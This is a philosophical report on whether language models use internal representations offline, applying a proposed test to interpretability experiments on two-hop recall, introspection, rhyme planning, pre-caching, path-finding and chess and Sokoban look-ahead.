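The streets of Paris do not affect the model while it answers. They affected it earlier, through people who wrote about them, but the same is true of an atlas. By the causal definition in Gładziejewski's companion paper, the model's use of any structure would be decoupled in the strong sense.

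If a language model counts as working offline whenever it describes Paris without current input from the city, so does anything else that produces words about Paris. A recorded tour commentary describes the Louvre just as well in a hotel room in Osaka. A defender of this criterion could fairly reply that the other conditions on structural representation exclude the recording, since no single condition has to rule out every case. But a model that turned each question directly into an answer would still count as working offline.

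A model sometimes has contact with what its text is about. If a user asks how many characters are in a line of the prompt, the target is in the prompt. If a user in Paris types "the bridge in front of me is closed", the model gets news of the bridge secondhand, as a dispatcher does when a driver calls.

### If the input is the prompt

Let $x$ be the prompt, $W$ the model's weights and $s$ any of its activations. Then

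$$s = f_W(x).$$

A language model's weights are the same for every prompt, so activations differ between two forward passes only because the prompts differ. Every forward pass starts from text, whereas a rat's place cells can fire while the rat is asleep.

This argument rules out too much. Suppose somebody phones a person in a European apartment and asks how far Shinjuku is from Ueno, and the person measures the distance on a map of Tokyo. A different question would have led to a different answer, but the map still determines the answer to this one. If dependence on a question ruled out offline use, it would rule out Gładziejewski's own example of complete detachment, as well as the emulator, whose calculations start from the last report.

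The prompt and the weights both contribute to the answer. Someone could change the answer by asking about the Eiffel Tower instead, or by training the model on texts that put Notre-Dame on the wrong side of the Louvre. The equation holds for any deterministic system with an input, so we can't use it to determine whether the weights work like the metal strip in a thermostat or like a map.

### The dot and the map

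Partial detachment allows offline use even when input is constant. A GPS map, like a language model, takes input all the time. Suppose satellite signals give a car's coordinates. The coordinates contain no information about a river, but the map shows one 200 meters ahead, with the only bridge to the left, and the driver turns left before the river comes into view. Gładziejewski counts this as offline use although the signals never stop.

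A prompt could mark a position in a language model's internal structure, much as satellite signals mark the driver's position on a map. The structure would then supply what surrounds that position. The comparison is imperfect because the driver can also see the road and correct a mistake, while a model has to wait for more text, such as a complaint from the user.

There are two ways to send the driver wrong, which are to move the dot or to alter the map. They suggest a test for language models. A model uses an internal state offline, at least partially, if the state

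1. carries information that the input does not state,
2. changes according to relations within the structure it belongs to, and
3. controls the output when an experimenter varies the state and the input separately.

In this report, the input states something if a reader who understands the words could report it without knowing or inferring anything else. For example, a prompt that only mentions Dallas does not state that Dallas is in Texas.

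The requirement about relations is there to exclude lists, in which, unlike on the ring-road map, each entry can change without affecting other answers.

The requirement about control needs two prompts, $x$ and $x'$, that differ in what the state is about. Let $F(x,s)$ be the output when the model reads $x$ but the experimenter sets the state to $s$. If the state controls the output, then in the relevant respect

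$$F(x,\,s(x')) = F(x',\,s(x')).$$

If the output stays at $F(x,s(x))$ instead, it follows the prompt by some other route.

This test is only a proposal, and it gives some wrong results. A pocket calculator passes when it works out (4 + 17) × 2. It holds the number 21, which nobody typed in, it gets that number by a rule that mirrors addition, and it would show a different result if someone altered the stored number. Few people would say the calculator uses a map offline. Facchin's smoke alarm might pass too, if the order of charges in its capacitor is enough of a structure. The test therefore can't replace the other three conditions.

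It also excludes cases that it should include. If someone says "picture a lighthouse" and you do, the input has already stated what you are picturing, but this is clearly offline activity. People who study a map of Tokyo to prepare for a trip may produce no output based on it for months. And a system with two independent routes to an answer could use a map on one of them and still give the same answer when an experimenter alters the map, because the other route compensates.

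### Texas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". A person would answer by first recalling that Dallas is in Texas, a state that neither the prompt nor the answer mentions. The researchers wanted to know whether the model also takes this step or had merely memorized a similar sentence.

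Single neurons are hard to interpret because they tend to serve several unrelated functions. The researchers therefore trained a substitute network with 30 million features, units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to one recognizable concept. They traced how features influenced one another on this prompt and grouped them under labels such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". In their diagram, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" leads to "Austin".

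The diagram describes the substitute model, so the researchers checked it by intervening on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital. They then ran the same analysis on a prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of "California" features. When they suppressed "Texas" and switched on "California" in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

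The state carries information that the prompt doesn't mention, and the answer followed the state even though the prompt still said "Dallas", which is what the test requires for control. But the researchers chose the strength of the intervention, and they suppressed a group by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal activity. A strong intervention shows that the state can override the prompt, but it is weaker evidence of how much the state contributes in an ordinary run. Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut operating alongside the two-step route. They present the experiment as proof that a two-step mechanism exists, not that it is common, and say their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

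They exchanged a single concept. The result fits a map of the United States, but it fits two lists equally well, one assigning cities to states and the other capitals to states. If the second list had the wrong entry for Texas, the model would get only the capital of Texas wrong.

### Thinking about aquariums

A model's activations can also concern something other than the text it is producing. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) told models to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In other runs, Lindsey told them not to think about the word.

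To measure the effect, he used a vector $c$ for the word, obtained by comparing activations on contrasting prompts, and calculated how closely the activations $h$ at each token of the sentence pointed in the same direction:

$$\cos(h,c)=\frac{h\cdot c}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}.$$

About two thirds of the way through Claude Opus 4.1's layers, the similarity was high when the model was told to think about aquariums, especially at certain tokens. When it was told not to, the similarity was lower but still slightly above zero. The basic pattern appeared in all the models he tested, including much weaker ones. Promising the model a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as telling it to. Prompts that put the word in a positive or negative phrase without directing the model to think about it produced a much smaller difference or none.

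This doesn't clearly count as offline use. Although the sentence has nothing to do with aquariums, the prompt names the word, so the state carries no information beyond what is in the input. The state doesn't seem to guide anything either. In Opus 4 and 4.1 it had faded to its usual level by the last layer, and Lindsey says it has effectively no effect on the output. In this respect it resembles the satnav running its demonstration route in a shop window, which nobody is following. As with Texas, the state concerns a single concept.

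The proposed test would be too strict if it ruled out the experiment altogether, because it would also rule out a person picturing a lighthouse on request. But the person can usually use the picture, for example to say whether the door is at the bottom. We would want to see the model do something similar with its aquarium.

In another experiment in the same study, Lindsey added the vector for a concept to a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time, and none of the standard models raised a false alarm in 100 runs without an injection. The prompt doesn't name the concept, but the experimenter added it to the activations, so its presence there doesn't show that the model consulted anything. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in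 AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large open-source models and found that they can detect that something is odd even when they can't reliably name the concept, and that their wrong guesses tend to be common, concrete words. Asking a model what it is thinking about is therefore a poor substitute for intervening on its activations.

### Spiders, ants and France

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), also from Anthropic, reports a larger set of interventions. Gurnee and colleagues start from global workspace theory, which holds that information in the brain becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared store that many specialized processes can read. They looked for something similar in language models by searching for states that dispose a model to say a particular word, now or later.

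Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The researchers measured how a small change in them would alter the final layer's activations at the same token or a later one, $t'$, and averaged the result over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Combined with the step that turns final activations into token scores, this gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The average matters because a single prompt would show only a state's effect in that prompt. To exchange two concepts, the researchers measure how far the activations extend along each concept's direction and swap the two amounts, leaving everything else unchanged.

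Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appeared in the middle layers, though neither the prompt nor the answer contains it. When they replaced it with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, replacing the unwritten middle term with a random alternative of the same type produced the answer that fits the alternative in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

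Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged the answers directly, to check whether the direction for "ant" just contains a bit of "6". Exchanging the middle terms took effect at earlier layers than exchanging the answers did, as we would expect if the model uses the animal to find the number of legs.

In a further experiment with 90 questions, they represented each middle term by averaging activations over prompts that imply it in different ways. They split this representation into a part made up of their word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% when they swapped the remainder. When they also held the word directions at their original values, swapping the remainder worked in 6% of trials. A probe that captured most of a state's variance could therefore miss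 most of what the model uses to reach its answer.

These experiments meet the requirements about unstated information and control, and they come with success rates, which the Texas experiment lacks. Another experiment shows that the same state can control the output in one task and not in another. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations at the question. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was about equally visible in the activations in both tasks, but only the choice of author depended on it.

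They also repeated the directed-thought experiment with a harder task, asking Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". "Nine" appeared in its middle layers and "seven" in later ones. This is better evidence than the aquariums, because the prompt contains neither number and the model has to calculate them. But the copied sentence came out the same, so the calculation again guided nothing at the time. They also found that merely mentioning a concept can activate it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it, which is a reason for some caution about directed thought in general.

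The result for countries looks most like the use of a map. The researchers exchanged "France" for "China" in the same way on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and every answer changed to the one for China. A single exchange wouldn't change all the answers if the model used a list with a separate entry for each question. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the exchange produced the answer for the new concept in 76 trials, and in 101 when it was twice as strong. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words, and it failed most often where the original concept had been only weakly active.

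Exchanging France for China changes which country is active but leaves any structure that relates the countries unchanged. The model then answers as if the question had been about China, which shows that it looks something up under "China". This could be China's place in a structure of related countries, or just a list of facts such as "Beijing, Chinese, Asia". Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge a limit of this kind. Their method can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all active, but not how the model binds them together, and they think it plausible that there is further structure the method can't detect. So these experiments show only that a single concept, or several at once, are active.

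To test for a map, an experimenter would have to change a relation, for example by moving Lyon to the position of Amiens, and leave the dot where it is. The Othello experiments do something close to this. They change one disc on a board that the prompt never states, and the predicted moves change accordingly. The Othello network is therefore the best candidate so far for partial detachment, but its board shows only the current position, whereas a player who uses a board to plan also tries out moves that nobody has made yet.

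## Planning before the words are written

When a language model writes ordinary text, preparing a word in advance is the nearest equivalent to trying out a move on a board. If the model's activations already represent a word that will appear eight tokens later, and it chooses the tokens in between to suit that word, then something that isn't in its input is guiding its output. Researchers call this latent planning because the plan is in the activations and not in the text.

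### An accountant

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object that most earlier work credited a model with planning as soon as a probe could predict its later words. A program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is perfectly predictable and plans nothing. They therefore define latent planning by what an internal representation of a word or concept does:

1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept at some point after the next token.
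2. Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to produce earlier text that the word or concept fits into.

They illustrate the difference with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model might already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and if removing that representation stopped it from writing "Austin" later, that would be forward planning. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation doesn't affect the text leading up to "Austin".

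The main test uses a sentence in which an earlier word depends on a later one. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right continuation is "an accountant". A model that usually writes "a" can choose "an" for the right reason only if its activations already contain something like "accountant".

Hanna and Ameisen tried this on five models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five did well on sentences that needed "a", but only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and the two smallest never chose it. In a similar task about dogs, models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so failure to work out the answer doesn't explain every error.

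The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, much as Lindsey and colleagues did for the capital of Texas. At the word "is", the 14-billion-parameter model had active features for "accountant", and these activated features that made "an" more probable. Setting the planning features to zero made the model worse at choosing "an". Multiplying them by five in sentences the model had got wrong made it much better, while multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help. The same changes made almost no difference to sentences that needed "a", presumably because the model writes "a" by default.

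Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" features simply add a little to the score for "an" directly, because the two words so often occur together. When they boosted the planning features while holding all other features fixed, the effect was much weaker, so most of it must pass through other features, such as those for choosing an article. Another objection is that "an accountant" is a single chunk for the model, like a long word in several tokens, and that completing a chunk isn't planning. They reply that models also plan when they write "there is 1 dog left", where "is 1" is a much less natural chunk. In both cases, though, the model plans only one word ahead.

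### Rabbit and habit

Rhyme allows a longer test, because a poet who wants a good rhyme has a reason to choose the second line's last word early. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet starting with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise, combining the sound of "grab it" with the subject of carrots when it reached the last word. They then weakened both features and added one for "green", repeating this at one token after another. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break.

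The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which helped produce "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model instead wrote a line ending in "habit", which described hunger as a powerful habit. This fits Hanna and Ameisen's definition of backward planning, which they took from this experiment.

In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word in 70% of cases. This figure counts only last words, and the published lines vary in how well they lead up to them. "Upon the meadow's verdant green", from a poem about moonlight, seems to lead up to "green", but the word seems out of place in "who tried to be helpful and green", from a limerick about a chatbot. In another poem, the "rabbit" feature produced "a timid hare", so it seems to represent the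 animal at least as much as the word.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their method misses some plans.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same mechanism in Qwen-3 and mostly found a different one. They gave the models 985 first lines, and the largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. It seemed to begin the second line without much of a plan. Near the end of the line, features that detect an approaching line ending became active and caused the model to retrieve the sound it had to match, such as "-ayed", from the end of the first line. This led to a word like "laid".

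To test for forward planning, researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strongly activated features for a different rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in roughly 40% of cases, a fairly high rate relative to how often they rhyme at all.

The test for backward planning was less favorable. The researchers took second lines written with and without this steering, removed the last word of each, and had the steered model supply it. If the steered lines led up to the new rhyme, the model should have found that rhyme more easily after them than after the original lines, but it did about equally well with both.

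There was some planning over shorter distances. In a small minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model had a feature for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before it wrote "in the night". When the researchers activated such features in the middle of simple children's stories, the larger models sometimes produced the whole phrase instead of just the noun. The effect depended heavily on how strongly the researchers activated the feature.

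### Two tests of a well-prepared rhyme

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion about a wider range of models. They tested 23 of them, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and used a simpler way of changing the rhyme. To turn a poem from "-ing" words to "-ight" words, they computed

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar h_{\text{-ight}}-\bar h_{\text{-ing}}),$$

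where each $\bar h$ is the model's average activation at the end of 85 first lines with that rhyme. They added $s$ to the activations at a single token and let the model write on.

After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", a model from Google's Gemma 2 family wrote a line about soaring above "where true joy will sing". With the steering vector added, it wrote that the bird was soaring above "bathed in a golden light", so both the ending and the words leading to it changed. In nearly all the models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally produced the right one. The exceptions were models that rhymed poorly even without steering.

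To measure backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word of a finished couplet, then had the model fill in that word. This took away the word it had to rhyme with. Every model still produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so something in the rest of the second line must have favored it. Lines written under steering favored the new rhyme to a similar degree. They conclude that all language models with at least a billion parameters plan implicitly.

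This result need not contradict Hanna and Ameisen, who found no strong backward planning in couplets even at 14 billion parameters, because the two tests measure different things. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model still had the first line and the steering to indicate the rhyme sound, so it could probably end either version of the line with a rhyme. Maar and colleagues removed both, so their test can detect slight preparation in the last few words. For example, "Bathed in a golden" is enough to suggest "light" even if the rest of the line wasn't built around it.

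Their closer look at one model, Gemma2 9B, fits this reading. Two of its attention heads (components that copy information from earlier tokens) are mostly responsible for applying the rhyme. In four couplets the researchers examined, changing only these heads reproduced between 59% and 93% of the effect of steering. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they usually affect the rhyme only toward the end of the second line. So most of these models probably prepare their rhymes, but over a phrase rather than a line.

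The strength of the evidence also depends on where the researchers add the vector. It worked in every model when added at the last word of the first line, here "wing". That is weak evidence of a plan, since pushing the activations at "wing" toward "-ight" may have the same effect as replacing "wing" with a word that ends in "-ight". Such a replacement would change the second line even if the model never planned ahead.

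The line break has no sound, so if steering works there, the model must have carried information about the rhyme forward from the word that set it. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

### A rhyme that a probe can find and the model ignores

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared what probes find at the line break with what models use there. They studied Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

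First they trained linear probes to predict the last word of the second line from the activations at various tokens. In ordinary prose, probes predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, the rhyming word came on average eight tokens after the line break, and probes at the line break predicted it far better than probes predicted words at that distance in prose. In the largest model of each family, the line-break probes also did clearly better than probes at the first word of the second line. This suggests that all three models prepare a rhyme at the line break.

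The researchers then used activation patching. One first line ended in "a sudden sense of fright", and a matching line ended in "fear". They ran the model on the "fright" version but replaced its activations at one token with those from the "fear" version, then checked whether the next line rhymed with "fright" or "fear". After one successful swap, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear".

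With the activations at the line break replaced at the best single layer, Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in 63% of runs. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B the same swap did almost nothing at any layer. Replacing the activations at all layers at once gave the same picture:

| Model | Switched rhyme after a swap at the rhyme word | Switched rhyme after a swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
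| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

A probe reads only the activations at the line break, so it can't show whether the model uses them. In Llama-3.1-70B, the activations there encode the rhyme, but the model takes the sound from the rhyme word itself. Ma and Rui suggest that unused information might get there because the line break attends strongly to the word before it. It would then pick up that word's sound even if no later computation used it.

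The difference appears even within one model family. Probes at the line break had an advantage in Gemma-3 models of every size, but the swap had no effect in the 12-billion-parameter model. A researcher with only the probe scores would have concluded that all of these models plan.

The positive result for Gemma-3-27B rests on only five pairs of first lines, with 20 runs for each. The success rate ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs, so the 95% interval around 63% runs from 48% to 78%. The experiment also measured only which rhyme the line ended with, so it provides evidence of forward planning but not of backward planning.

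Ma and Rui leave open whether the model uses information at the line break in ordinary runs or only when a different rhyme is inserted there. Some of their results favor the first possibility. Around layer 30, swaps at the rhyme word stop changing the ending just as swaps at the line break start to, which suggests that the model itself moves the rhyme information from the rhyme word to the line break. Ma and Rui traced this transfer to five attention heads. Sending the other rhyme through these heads alone changed the ending in 57% of runs, about nine tenths of the effect of replacing everything at the line break.

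The other models may still plan, despite the failure at the line break. They may choose a word later in the line, or store a plan somewhere the researchers didn't look.

### Preparing without planning

A network trained to predict the next token could still learn to prepare for later ones. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) explains how. When a model processes the twentieth token of a text, it can read the activations it computed at the fifth. When training corrects a mistake at the twentieth token, it can therefore also adjust the computation at the fifth. The model could learn to compute things at the fifth token that are useless there but helpful later. Wu and colleagues call this pre-caching.

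A less interesting possibility, which they call breadcrumbs, is that the information that helps most with the next token is also what later tokens need. For instance, working out that a text is about banking helps to predict both the next word and the word ten places on. The model would then compute information useful for later tokens without any training pressure to look ahead.

To separate the two, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models, in which mistakes at later tokens do not affect how training adjusts earlier computation. These models can still use what they computed earlier, but they never learn to compute anything for later tokens. If ordinary models rely on pre-caching, they should do better than myopic ones.

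The researchers first built a task where looking ahead pays. The network receives a series of random numbers. Usually it only has to repeat the current number $x_n$, but now and then it has to give

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i}),$$

a sum over the ten numbers before it. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a small network, so it helps to compute each sine when its number arrives. The ordinary network learned to do this. When sums were due 30% of the time, its error was 0.003, against 1.03 for the myopic network and 1.26 for a network that always answers zero.

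For real text, the difference was small. A model with GPT-2's design reached an average surprisal of 3.28 per token with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, so the ordinary model gave the right token about 13% more probability ($e^{0.12}\approx1.13$). A version that couldn't use earlier activations scored 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of earlier text without having learned to prepare for later text. Most of what a probe finds about later words in such a small model could be breadcrumbs.

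Wu and colleagues found that pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to the largest they tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. This fits the finding that planning for "an accountant" improves with size. The models people use now are far larger than the ones Wu and colleagues tested.

Pre-caching still differs from planning. The network that stores sines prepares for a later task, but the stored sines don't affect what it outputs in the meantime. Drawing on work by Bachmann and Nagarajan, Hanna and Ameisen suggest why backward planning in particular might develop slowly. In pre-training, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives the "an" from the training text as its next token, so it never has to continue a sentence from its own mistake. A model trained by reward on its own answers does have to, and may learn to avoid such mistakes. Maar and colleagues found stronger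 signs of planning in models with further training than in the corresponding base models, as one would expect on this account, though other explanations are possible.

How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small networks from scratch on different kinds of text. They compressed the activations for a prompt into a short code, and compressed the activations from which the network chose each later token in the same way. They then measured the mutual information between the two codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

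$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

On sentences from an artificial grammar, the prompt was most informative about the first new token and about a fifth as informative about the eleventh. Neighboring words largely determine what comes next in such sentences, so looking further gains little. The pattern was different when the task was to find a route.

### Finding a path

The route task is closer to reading a map. A prompt lists the connections in a network of numbered points, in random order, and the model has to write a path from point 1 to point 2. The numbers are arbitrary labels. Suppose 1 connects to 5 and 6, 5 to 8, 6 to 9, 9 to 2, and 8 to nothing else. A model that picks the first step without looking ahead has an even chance of writing 5, which leads to a dead end at 8.

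On short paths, with two points between start and goal, the prompt's code was more informative about the second point than the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to someone working backward from the goal. In the example, that person would notice that only 9 connects to 2, then that 6 connects to 9, and so start with 6.

They also asked whether a network keeps track of paths it doesn't take. Each prompt contained two correct paths and a decoy that shared no points with them. When the network had written one correct path, the researchers compared how informative the prompt's code was about the other correct path and about the decoy. With standard next-token training, the code was 7.6 times as informative about the correct path as about the decoy when paths were short, and 1.45 times when they were long. The networks also found fewer of the long paths, 60% compared with 92% of the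 short ones.

The network may have compared both routes and chosen one. But it could also have preserved information about the unused path by marking every point with a connection to the goal, without comparing the routes. Mutual information can't distinguish these possibilities, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues don't treat it as a direct measure of planning. They also didn't change the activations to see whether the network would take a different route.

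Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, describes another way an unchosen option can appear in a probe's results. If there are two candidates and a probe can tell from the activations which one the model will choose, it can find the other by elimination. To rule this out, one of his experiments compared pairs of small symbolic worlds that had the same choice and the same candidates, and differed only in how an unchosen option continued. The probe identified the right candidate 52.1% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. Sion notes that a different probe might find unchosen futures, so he doesn't conclude that models never represent them. He also thinks a successful probe would not have shown that the model worked such a future out.

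### Holding a word and running a model

The rhyme experiments that change activations avoid the problem of relying on probes, but they find a word or a sound in the activations, which doesn't show that the model is simulating anything. An alarm clock set for seven holds a time that hasn't come yet, and the setting controls what the clock will do, but the clock doesn't simulate the morning. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku can hold "rabbit" from the line break onward without simulating anything that a rabbit or a poem might do.

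The emulator in motor control changes state with each command it tests, whereas a language model that has settled on a word only has to keep that word until it writes it. The language model can do this and still be wrong about whether the word will fit. To use the relations among the parts of a map, it would have to run a model of the domain, so that it could find out what would follow from a step, reject the step, and try another.

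In backward planning, the held word is more than an alarm setting or a delayed response, because it changes what the model writes on the way to that word. For the test of decoupled use, "rabbit" is information that the prompt doesn't state, and it controls the output when researchers change it. However, the experiments don't show a change that follows from relations within a larger structure.

A defender could reply that rhyming does involve a structure, the sounds of English words. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 represents a rhyme such as "-ayed" with one feature for the vowel and another for the final consonant. Perhaps the model gets from "stayed" to "laid" by moving through a kind of map of sounds, but a rhyming dictionary, which is a list, would serve equally well. Even with a map, finding a word that rhymes with another is a single step and doesn't involve working out where that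 step would lead.

The path-finding networks come closer, since a path is a series of steps and each step depends on the connections. They also predict tokens from left to right, as language models do. But they lack an experiment in which someone changes the activations, and the best evidence of that kind comes from games.

### Knight to g6

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs. Leela normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. The researchers used only the network, which processes a position once and assigns a probability to every legal move.

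In one of the puzzles, White should move a knight to g6, where a pawn can take it. After the pawn takes it, White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because the rook can give checkmate two moves later, counting each player's move separately.

The network has the same basic design as many language models, but it processes the 64 squares of the board instead of tokens, and each square has its own activations. The researchers could therefore test whether the network uses its activations for h4, where nothing has happened yet, to choose the knight move. They changed the position slightly, such as by adding or removing a piece, so that the best move was different. They then ran the network on the original position, replacing the activations for one square at a time with those from the changed position.

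Across about 22,500 puzzles, replacing the activations for the square of the third move lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, which would take its probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the square of the first move and the one that the researchers had altered, replacing the activations for the most influential other square lowered the log odds by only 0.55, which would take the probability from 50% to about 37%.

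They also found parts of the network that connect the future move to the present one. One attention head often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Cutting this connection did more harm than cutting all of the head's 4,095 others. Dozens of other heads connect squares according to how particular pieces move. In a "knight head", for example, each square draws on the squares a knight's move away. When the third move was a knight move, the researchers tested whether such heads carried information onward from the knight's future square, as they would if the network were working out what the knight could do there.

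The rhyme experiments lack this combination. Leela's designers gave each square its own place in the network, and the attention heads connect these places much as pieces connect the squares of a board. The network uses this arrangement to choose its current move based on a move that hasn't been played yet. If that is what it is doing, it runs a small model of chess while the actual board stays the same.

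Jenner and colleagues chose difficult puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version doesn't, so their results provide little evidence about ordinary positions. In 83% of these puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. The researchers also didn't gradually distort a knight head to see whether play gets steadily worse. That would be the most direct test of whether success depends on how closely the connections match the rules of chess.

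Later work suggests that the look-ahead is real but unreliable. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though how much it does so varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' analyses on puzzles that the network "forgets", and argues that learned habits can override its look-ahead. If so, the network sometimes computes a good continuation but plays a different move. The structure would then be in offline use without guiding the move.

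### Pushing boxes

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a warehouse worker has to push boxes onto marked squares. The worker can't pull, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there, and even a bad first push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that learned the game from rewards. The network is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no separate component for predicting the effects of its moves. The researchers trained probes for concepts that a planner would need and used them to track plans as they formed in the activations. They then intervened on the plans and confirmed that this affected what the network did.

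The agent's method strongly resembled a search that works forward from the start and backward from the goal, with several parts running at once. The plans also appeared at the same stage of training as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computation. That ability is especially relevant to offline use because the warehouse doesn't change while the agent computes, so any improvement has to come from what the agent does with information it already has.

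Neither the chess network nor the Sokoban agent is a language model. Leela takes in a whole board at once and chooses a move. The Sokoban agent learned by acting in its puzzle and receiving rewards. Each had to master one small domain with fixed rules, where looking ahead is constantly useful. A language model is trained on text about all kinds of subjects, and much of that text can be predicted quite well without looking ahead.

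Still, the chess result counters one argument against planning in language models. Kambhampati and colleagues, whom Maar and colleagues cite, argue that a system which spends the same amount of time on every token can't be reasoning in a principled way. Leela's network also does a fixed amount of computation for each move, in 15 layers, yet it seems to look several moves ahead within that computation. A fixed number of layers limits how far ahead a network can look, but doesn't rule out looking ahead.

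An experimenter could use an invented town to look for the same thing in a language model. The prompt would describe the streets and bridges and ask for directions to the station. Before the model wrote the first turn, the experimenter would find the activations that represent a bridge near the end of the route and replace them with the activations for a closed bridge. If the model was working through the route in advance, its first turn should change when the closure requires a different start and otherwise stay the same. If it had selected only the name of the first street, there would be no reason to expect this pattern.

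## Whether step-by-step reasoning is offline use

A language model can look ahead within a single forward pass, but it can also write out intermediate steps before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. Writing out these steps seems much closer to studying a map at home than choosing a rhyme does.

Suppose a user gives a model this puzzle. Six people, A to F, sit in order round a table. B and C swap seats, then C and D. Who is now opposite C? Opposite people are three seats apart, so the model can find the answer by writing out the seating after each swap:

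| | Seats 1 to 6 | Opposite C |
|---|---|---|
| At first | A B C D E F | F |
| After B and C swap | A C B D E F | E |
| After C and D swap | A D B C E F | A |

### The case for

The model produces the second and third rows itself. There is no table and nobody has moved, so no signal from a table could control or correct what it writes. The model could equally work out that C would end up opposite E if C and D swapped first.

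The rows also look like a map. Letters three places apart stand for people who face each other, and each row follows from the one before by the relations among the seats. The second row contains information that the question doesn't state. Working out the next row takes all or most of this one, because the answers alone don't contain enough information. Someone who knows only that C is opposite E can't tell who will be opposite C after the next swap, since that depends on who is opposite D.

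The remaining requirement for offline use is that the rows control the answer. To test this, an experimenter could exchange D and E in the second row, making it A C B E D F, and let the model continue. A model that uses the row will swap C and D in it and answer "D", while one that works directly from the question will still answer "A".

### The case against

When the model writes the third row, the second row is already in its input. A forward pass that processes "A C B D E F" and an instruction to swap C and D is responding to text that is present, much as a thermostat responds to the current temperature.

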